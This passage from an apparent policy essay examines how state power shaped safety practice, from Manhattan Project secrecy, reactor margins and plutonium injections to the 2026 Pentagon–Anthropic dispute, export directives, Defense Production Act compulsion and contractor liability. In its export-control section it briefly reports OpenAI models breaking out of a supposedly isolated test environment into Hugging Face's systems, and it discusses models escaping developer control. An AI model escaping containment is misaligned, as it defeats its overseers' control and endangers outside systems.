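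Three project scientists set out the full argument in a 1946 report, LA-602. For a fire to spread through air, each newly heated region must gain more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. The gains come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Per nucleus, the rate of gain is ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q, where N is the density of nitrogen nuclei, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily they react at a given temperature, and Q is the energy each reaction releases. The main loss occurs when the hot nuclei heat the surrounding electrons, which radiate that energy away through the transparent air.

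The report's calculations deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever a quantity was unknown. For instance, they used the highest plausible energy for every reaction and assumed that nuclei reacted almost whenever they touched. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, according to the report's abstract, which is reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, fell to only about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. But a bomb would have had to consume more than a thousand tonnes of material to heat a large enough sphere of air, some 57 metres in radius, to that temperature, whereas the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

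The project's scientists deserve credit for taking a strange and unwelcome idea seriously. Ord's criticism is that secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking their answer. The scientists badly wanted the bomb to be possible, and a handful of people in one country settled a question that concerned everyone. The written report came a year after the first explosion and ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor.

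Ord compares the Manhattan Project's calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere with the predictions for the Castle Bravo test of 1954. American weapons scientists assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the Castle Bravo explosion, but it did, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Their error concerned the size of the explosion, not atmospheric ignition, but it was a serious mistake in a related calculation by people with more time and better data than the Manhattan Project scientists. Ord suggests that even a secret project could have appointed one team to argue against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently.

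### Hanford's spare capacity

The physicists' confidence was less justified at Hanford, where DuPont built the B Reactor, the first full-scale plutonium production reactor. Its output was to be more than a million times that of the first experimental reactor in Chicago. There was no time for another pilot plant or rigorous testing, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, so DuPont's engineers turned the physicists' ideas into blueprints just ahead of the construction crews.

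Uranium fuel sat in aluminium tubes that ran through a block of graphite. The physicists calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 tubes. DuPont installed 2,004, and some scientists complained that the company was being too cautious, as Gosling records. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* names the engineer George Graves, whose colleagues wrote a comic poem about his insistence on having "stuff to spare". Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits his colleague Worthington and describes a margin of one third as normal practice in chemical engineering.

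Workers loaded the first fuel on 13 September 1944. The reactor started, lost power over several hours, shut down, and later started again by itself. Xenon-135, a gas that forms as the reactor runs, was absorbing neutrons faster than the chain reaction could replace them. The reaction recovered as the xenon decayed. Nobody had seen the effect at lower power. Workers loaded the extra tubes, and the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 in use, so it needed almost all of DuPont's margin.

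This margin was more for production than for safety, since a stalled reactor would have delayed the schedule without endangering the town. But Hanford's planners also allowed for gaps in the theory when protecting people. They kept the reactors at least a mile apart and allowed nothing within four miles of the chemical separation plants (Nuclear Museum, *Hanford, WA*). In Nuclear Museum's *Exploring the Reactor*, former Hanford engineers explain that if the power failed, tanks of hydraulic oil weighed down by piled rocks would push the control rods in and stop the reaction.

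DuPont did all this when it already had a government indemnity. *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* reproduces a passage from Groves's memoir that suggests why both sides stayed careful. They remembered the women who had painted watch dials with radium during the First World War, many of whom later fell ill or died. Groves also thought that no group of insurers could have covered hazards whose nature, duration and extent nobody could predict.

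### The criticality accidents

Los Alamos had no such engineering culture in its most dangerous experiments. Physicists tested how close a lump of plutonium was to a chain reaction by surrounding it by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it, stopping just short of the critical point. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly. He knocked it away, but the burst of radiation killed him 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same piece of plutonium, holding two halves of a metal shell apart with the blade of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and he died nine days later.

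Wartime urgency cannot be the whole explanation, since Japan had announced its surrender before either accident. Slotin knew what had killed Daghlian, and the laboratory had reviewed its procedures after that death, but it still let operators do the experiment by hand. It moved such work to remote control only after the second accident.

### Radiation, lawsuits and what the public heard

The Manhattan Project set up a health division in 1942 to protect workers and the public and to establish how much radiation a person could tolerate. Robert Stone, the health director at the Chicago laboratory, wrote in 1943 that so many people had never before been exposed to so much radiation. No private employer of the time had a comparable programme, and the division is one of the clearer cases of state control bringing protection that might not otherwise have existed.

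In November 1945, two months after Daghlian's death, Groves told a Senate committee that radiation had killed few people in Japan and that doctors called it "a very pleasant way to die". His own medical staff had given him material that did not support this.

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body retains it. The results helped to set plutonium limits for workers. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter in the 1995 final report of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), describes how the new Atomic Energy Commission responded when it learned of the injections. In December 1946 a medical officer had recommended releasing one of the papers on them because it revealed nothing that the rules protected. Two months later a declassification officer refused. He wrote that the paper would have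 "a very poor effect on the public" and, if there were no proper consent documents, would expose the experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit".

That year the Commission's general manager also began to require that experiments offer some prospect of benefit to the patient and, by November, that patients give informed consent in writing. These rules from a civilian state agency gave patients real protection, but they also gave officials another reason to hide earlier experiments. The Commission would declassify only experiments that met both requirements, and all seventeen injections carried out before the rules met neither. Many plutonium safety procedures relied on data from a full 1950 report that the public could not see until 1971.

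In December 1948 the manager at Oak Ridge proposed telling workers leaving the weapons programme if their exposure had exceeded the government's daily limits, and giving medical help to those who later fell ill. An advisory panel to the Atomic Energy Commission rejected the idea, according to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989). AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the judgement of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failures to be honest about it. ACHRE recommended that the government personally apologise to and compensate experimental subjects if it had withheld information from them to avoid embarrassment or legal liability, and had thereby denied them the chance to seek redress.

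It is hard to tell from wartime documents whether officials were protecting military secrets or avoiding lawsuits, because both motives led to the same classification stamp. The difference is visible in the 1947 papers, because the Commission refused release even though the laboratory directors had said it would not harm the national interest.

### The German bomb

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, and that fear was reasonable. Germany had the discoverer of fission, an official project from 1939 and enough industry to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than America spent on the bomb. By April 1942 its physicists had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they never argued for a huge expansion, the government gave the work a lower priority in 1942, and Germany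 never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The Americans did not know this, and for a long time they made surprisingly little effort to find out. By mid-1943 some senior scientists were so afraid that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material that they began designing such a weapon themselves. They dropped the idea when further analysis made a German attack look unlikely. Ord takes the episode as evidence that knowing too little about a rival can speed up dangerous work. But he adds that accurate news would probably have hurried the Americans before 1942, and in 1942 would very likely have led Germany to expand its project.

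Better evidence came late in 1944, when an American intelligence mission following the armies across Europe captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the project had its factories. Just over half of its spending to August 1945 fell in 1944, so the project spent most of its money after Germany had fallen behind.

The work did not slow. Groves wanted firmer proof that Germany had no bomb, the war with Japan continued, and stopping would have meant abandoning an enormous investment months before it produced anything. Some people had also begun to think about the Soviet Union. Many of the physicists had joined for a different reason, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

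### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, seems to have been the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, he asked to go home. Security officers produced a file and accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets, but he refuted most of what was in it. They let him leave that December on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so his reasons for leaving could not influence them.

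Others stayed and argued. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before it was used, to try to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill blocked the plan. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under the chemist and physicist James Franck warned in a report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before international observers. A government committee had already recommended using it on Japan. The same month, a panel of four leading scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration but could not propose one likely to end the war.

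In July Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. About seventy people signed at Chicago. Teller did not sign, because Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed to have taken that advice. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves and the military made every effort to keep the petition from Truman, who appears not to have seen it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

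Historians still dispute whether a warning or a demonstration would have ended the war, so the objectors were not necessarily right. But the officials responsible for finishing the bomb also controlled whether objections reached their superiors, and they used that control in Szilard's case.

### The routes of bypass in the wartime record

The history of the bomb shows the absorption route most clearly. The physicists built a system for withholding results, and the state took it over and made it far stricter. Breit's committee had kept secrets from Germany and promised eventual publication. Army and then Commission officials later decided what would stay secret, and by 1947 they were using that power to protect the government from its own citizens.

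The project offers no clear example of an override, mainly because there were few commitments to override. No laboratory had promised to stop if Germany dropped out, so continuing the work broke no promise. Rotblat and the Chicago scientists had a reason for joining, but it did not bind anyone else. Exemption applies only loosely. Secrecy shielded both the ignition calculation and the plutonium injections from the outside criticism that science and medicine normally rely on, but the project had never agreed to submit to that criticism.

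DuPont was the most careful participant, even though it had an indemnity. Secrecy weakened the government's incentive to be careful, because patients and workers could not sue over exposures that nobody had told them about.

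## How public money, contracts and compulsion can displace a firm's safety rules

Unlike the wartime laboratories, AI companies have made safety promises that a state could override. In 2026 the American government tried to override one of these promises by using its position as a customer and threatening legal compulsion. Its powers over funding, exports and secrecy can also weaken a company's safety rules, though in one case that year it used such powers to impose a stricter rule than the company's own.

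### Grants, loans and shares

A government can attach conditions to a grant, such as requiring a developer to deliver a model by a certain date or to let an agency use it without restrictions. The developer can refuse the grant, so if these conditions override its safety rules, they do so with its agreement. A loan can weaken those rules more slowly. A borrower that delays a release may struggle to make its repayments, so it has less incentive to pause even if the lender never mentions safety.

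Owning shares in a firm gives the state a financial interest in its decisions. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded, without asking for a board seat. If it took a similar stake in a frontier developer, it would profit when the company released models sooner, while also deciding which models were too dangerous to release. Intel has no safety policy comparable to a frontier developer's, so its case can't show how a government would handle that conflict.

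The main legal limit is that Congress has to provide the money. The Supreme Court also held in 2013 that the government may not use a grant to dictate what the recipient says outside the funded programme. The ruling protects a company's public advocacy better than the rules for its products.

Public money is probably too small to have much influence over the largest developers. The Genesis Mission has no budget of its own, whereas Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Public money would have more influence over a small developer, or over a large one whose private investors had lost patience.

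### The contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a government buys access to a model, it also agrees to a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. The main American dispute so far over a company's safety rules began when the Pentagon tried to remove such a list. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of them undisputed.

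American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was already looser than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

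In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

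In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave two reasons for refusing. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

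The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses can veto their decisions. Michael said Anthropic had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

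That is a reasonable concern, since a commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. But it is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

### The threats and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

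Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

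Hegseth had told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon, reportedly with a "safety layer" that both parties had accepted. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press obtained. Some employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

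OpenAI's agreement weakened Anthropic's bargaining position whether or not the safety layer worked, because the Pentagon could now use another frontier developer. But it could not switch at once. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two courts, two statutes

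Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each statute. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

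| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the statute covers | Sabotage or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
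| Cause of the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | A disagreement over contract terms |
| Right to respond before the penalty | Yes | No, because the need was urgent |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" matters most for voluntary safety rules. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority as taking the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Training a model to refuse certain tasks fits that definition. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives made no difference. A safeguard built into a model can therefore be the legal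 ground for excluding its developer from Pentagon work. Such safeguards remain legal, but a developer that uses them may now lose some customers.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the words around it in the statute, and warned that the government could now designate as a risk any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in the National Law Review, reads the ruling even more broadly, suggesting that a software company might also qualify if it can cut off a customer for not paying or send out an update.

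The courts also disagreed about how much the Pentagon had to fear from Anthropic. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new model before use. The government had dropped its earlier claim that the company might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden changes. The D.C. Circuit thought this fear was reasonable because Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude.

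Lin inferred retaliation from the timing of the measures and from the language of Trump and Hegseth, who had attacked the company's ideology and its "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating. Retaliation seems to me the better explanation for the ban on all business with defence contractors, because a disagreement over contract terms would not require it. However, the D.C. Circuit reviewed only a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work.

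Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and her order limits only the further penalties it can impose on the company for speaking out. Even in her view, a government can legally refuse to buy unless a firm removes a safety restriction.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that it would not allow the use of Claude for battlefield management or weapons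 development, restrictions broader than the two prohibitions described in the California ruling.

The request was still pending in late November 2026, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors did for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling left other federal agencies free to use Anthropic's products.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act can remove a safety restriction. The relevant parts of the Act are Title I, which gives the president power over orders and scarce materials, and Title III, which lets him pay for new production.

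Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other work, if he judges the order necessary for national defence. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. If the government used this power against an AI developer's usage policy, it would override the policy directly, because the developer could no longer refuse the contract. The Act also protects companies from liability for damages when they obey such orders.

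The Commerce Department's regulations allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not sell. Anthropic could have argued that the two prohibitions were regular terms, and that a Claude without them was not a product it sold. The government could have replied that it wanted the model it already had, without two clauses in the contract. The restrictions were weak in that removing them required no engineering, and this would have helped the government. An order to retrain a model so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, because the company would have to make something new, possibly something it believed to be unsafe.

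A government claim on private companies' computing power would also rest on Title I, which covers scarce materials. To control supply in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. If he made those findings for advanced chips, a state project that had signed no safety commitments could take computing power from companies that had, which would be the exemption route. The same order could slow private training, so its effect on safety would depend on how carefully the state project worked.

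Title III allows the government to use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase to create capacity that private industry would not provide in time. The president normally has to find that such a shortfall exists, but can waive this requirement in a national emergency. Congress has to supply the money. For AI, the likely uses are chip factories, power stations and data centres. Funding these would not directly make a company break a safety promise, but a developer that had agreed to deliver on a government timetable in return for a guaranteed purchase would lose more by delaying a release than one without such a deal.

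Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, so lawmakers regularly have a chance to add conditions. They could, for example, require that any order for an AI model comply with the developer's published safety limits.

### When the state was the brake

In June 2026 the government also used its power over exports to stop Anthropic from supplying models that the company had been willing to supply. The Commerce Department told the company to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, write that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

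The reported motive was cyber security. Anthropic had announced that a preview of its most advanced model could find critical weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser without help. As a safety measure, the directive was fast and forceful. The state made Anthropic withdraw a model with one instruction, which no signatory to a voluntary agreement could have done.

The department's general authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the directive could affect users there as well as abroad. The Act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, which Lin had used to strike down Hegseth's designation. A company therefore has a weaker legal defence against an export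 order than against exclusion from a contract.

Anthropic says that the interruption began on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The article gives no reason for the reversal, so it is unclear whether the government had found the models safer than it feared, obtained new safeguards, or decided that the disruption to allies was too great. Other developers cannot tell from the episode what requirements a model must meet to avoid the same restrictions.

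This was a case of absorption, because the government replaced the company's decision about release with its own. For those 18 days the government's rule was stricter than Anthropic's. But an export licence only governs who receives a model. It would not stop a developer from training a more dangerous model or testing it carelessly. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar criticism of rules on public release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, from an internal test environment that OpenAI wrongly believed was isolated.

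Anthropic has since drafted a bill that would make such a power narrower and more predictable. Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and only at the Commerce Department's request. There would have to be an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

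The draft would make a repeat of June's directive much harder. It would also give outsiders a published standard and a judge, neither of which they had in June. But a company that the law would regulate wrote the thresholds, and they are high. A government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe might act too late against a model whose dangers were serious but uncertain. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

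### Classification

A developer that wants classified government work needs security clearance for its staff and premises. Anthropic obtained Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Employees who describe classified work to outsiders without permission can face prosecution, and the usual ways of checking a safety promise, such as published test results and independent research, are not available for it.

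Secrecy can also prevent the company from checking whether the government is following its rules. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the two prohibitions while they were in force, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from a contractor.

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A contract usually gives the government that control, but a developer's privately funded research remains its own. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment anyone produces it, and no equivalent law covers AI. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, which were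 among the motives of the officials who withheld the plutonium papers in 1947. An outsider can rarely prove such a motive without seeing the document.

The framework behind the June 2026 order on federal vetting is confidential, which makes it hard for the public to check whether a developer has kept a voluntary commitment. Suppose a developer has agreed to delay any model that fails the government's tests, and then releases a new model. The public can't tell whether the model passed, officials lowered the standard or they allowed an exception. A developer that had kept its commitment could not prove it either. And because participation is voluntary, a company might leave the arrangement without anyone outside noticing.

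Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could guide an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which dangers it tests for, which official decides, and how many models it has delayed. Congressional committees with security clearance could check the rest. They could not make their findings public, but unlike outsiders, they could question officials and withhold money.

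### Whether private revenue protects a firm

Anthropic's example suggests that a rich enough company can refuse the state's terms. In November it raised about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and doubted that the designation had done it special harm. A developer with many private customers can afford to lose one government contract.

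But the government's wider measures threatened those private customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It never had to absorb the full loss, because Lin's injunction restored most of the earlier position within a month. She rejected the government's argument from the company's rising valuation for this reason. Anthropic's survival is therefore evidence that private revenue and a quick court order can together sustain a firm, but it is little evidence of whether revenue alone could have done so.

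Revenue also doesn't exempt a company from government orders. Anthropic could turn down a contract, but it had to comply with the export directive, and disobeying a Title I order would have carried criminal penalties. A wealthy company can pay lawyers to challenge an order, but their chances of success depend on which law the government uses.

Even with its private income, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions before it refused to go further. A smaller developer, or one whose investors wanted government business, would probably have given up more. Anthropic's two prohibitions also apply only to Claude, so they don't stop the Pentagon from using other companies' models for the purposes Anthropic objected to.

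## How liability protection changes the incentive to be careful

A company that would have to pay for an accident has a financial reason to prevent one. A state that wants the company's work can weaken that reason by agreeing to pay the damages itself or by stopping victims from suing, even if the company's safety commitments stay the same.

### Who pays after an accident

"Liability protection" can mean several arrangements that treat victims and taxpayers differently. A liability *cap* limits the damages a firm can owe, and a liability *shield* removes them. Under an *indemnity*, the state promises to cover damages the firm owes, as it did for DuPont at Hanford, so victims can still sue and collect. The *government-contractor defence* is a shield that American courts created for firms that build what the government told them to build. Under *pre-emption*, a national law displaces state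 laws on the same matter. It may cancel only a duty, such as a state rule that developers must report accidents, or it may also cancel the right to sue.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost of the harm | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The firm up to the limit, victims above it | All |
| Shield | Victims | Regulators' rules, and any conditions of the shield |
| Indemnity | Taxpayers | All, but a breach costs the firm less |
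| Government-contractor defence | Victims | To follow the government's specification and warn of known dangers |
| Pre-emption | Victims, if the national law also ends their state claims; otherwise the firm | Those in the national law, and any state duties it spares |

### Building what the government ordered

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that Boyle could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer.

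In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment owes no damages under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The majority reasoned that officials choosing a military design must trade safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not remake that choice. If juries could, suppliers would refuse the work or charge more for it.

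The Court added the duty to warn because, without it, a supplier that disclosed a danger might lose the contract, while one that kept quiet would not be liable. But the duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about, and a supplier that tests less will know of fewer. The rule therefore gives suppliers more reason to disclose known dangers than to look for unknown ones. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the defence would protect a firm even if the defect was obvious, so long as the firm had missed it and an official had approved the plans, perhaps without really looking at them.

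An AI developer would probably struggle to use this defence for an ordinary product. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The manufacturer remains liable because the government has no particular interest in which way the hatches open, and a developer should likewise remain liable when an agency buys access to a standard AI model. A developer would have a better case if officials had specified the feature that caused the harm, for instance by ordering it to remove the model's refusal to plan cyberattacks. The state would then have overridden a safety rule and, provided the developer had disclosed what it knew of the danger, also excused it from paying for the harm.

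In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the defence. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a military contractor at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan, built a bomb there with tools he had signed out at work and killed five people. The Army mainly blamed the contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise him. An appeals court barred an injured soldier's lawsuit because the claim arose from combat operations under military command. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision. By this reasoning, a developer whose contract leaves safeguards to its own judgement would still be answerable for careless ones, even in wartime.

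### Compulsion without indemnity

A legal defence helps a firm win a lawsuit, but it does not pay for the lawyers or a settlement. This became expensive for two chemical companies that made Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. One of them, Thompson, first declined to bid for the work, according to the appeals court's opinion on Justia. Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996) reports that Thompson took the contract only after the Pentagon threatened to compel it to do the work under the Defense Production Act. The military set the formula and had the companies mark the drums with only an orange band to identify the contents.

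In the late 1970s veterans began to sue over dioxin, a toxic by-product in the defoliant. In May 1984, hours before the trial, the manufacturers agreed to set up a $180 million fund. Two of them, Hercules and Thompson, paid about $18.8 million and $3.1 million of this. Together they had also spent more than $9 million on their defence, and they asked the government to reimburse them.

In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim six to two. The contracts contained no promise of indemnity, and the majority would not infer one from the fact that the government had compelled Thompson, dictated the formula and known more about the hazards. Federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so an official was unlikely to have agreed to an open-ended promise. Congress had also passed detailed laws on when the government may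 indemnify a contractor, which would be pointless if courts could read an indemnity into any contract. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the companies should have a chance to prove an implied promise, because a firm that knew as much as the government did would have wanted insurance and probably charged enough to buy it.

Hercules had been fairly careful. According to the appeals court's opinion, it learned of the health risks in 1965 and changed its process, and from 1966 its product contained no measurable dioxin. But the manufacturers divided the settlement by market share, so making a cleaner product did not reduce what Hercules paid. The threat of damages gives firms a reason to be careful only if somebody can tell careful firms from careless ones. Telling them apart could be difficult for AI when, for example, an attacker has used several companies' models.

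Thompson also relied on section 707 of the Defense Production Act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under that section, nobody is liable for damages for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. The Court described this as "immunity, not indemnity". A firm can raise it as a defence against a plaintiff, but cannot use it to make the government reimburse the firm if it loses or settles.

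The scope of the immunity is still uncertain. The government argued in *Hercules* that it covers only complaints from customers whose orders the firm delayed to serve the government first. The appeals court had agreed, and the Supreme Court left the point open. *Defending the Producers*, an article for defence lawyers, argues that section 707 should also protect a compelled manufacturer from people whom its product injures. A developer that obeyed an order to supply a model without its usual restrictions could not be sure which reading a court would adopt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), the section is exempt from the Act's expiry date, so it will outlast many of the powers it accompanies.

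A firm that wants the state to pay needs a written agreement, usually under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets the president waive ordinary contracting rules for national defence. Under the standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), the government covers claims by outsiders for death, injury and property damage, but only for losses that insurance does not cover and that result from a risk the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The head of the agency must also find each payment just and reasonable.

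Under the clause, if a director or senior manager is guilty of wilful misconduct, the firm loses its cover for damage to its own property and for most claims by the government, but keeps its cover for claims by the public. Taxpayers could therefore have to compensate outsiders harmed by managers' deliberate wrongdoing. This helps the victims, who might otherwise have to sue a bankrupt company, but it does little to make managers careful.

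An AI contract could use this clause if officials were willing to define a risk such as a model escaping its developer's control as unusually hazardous. The clause would probably not protect the same company's commercial products, because it covers only harm from the risk that the contract defines.

### An example with numbers

A small model shows how much these arrangements could matter. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the risk of any real AI system.

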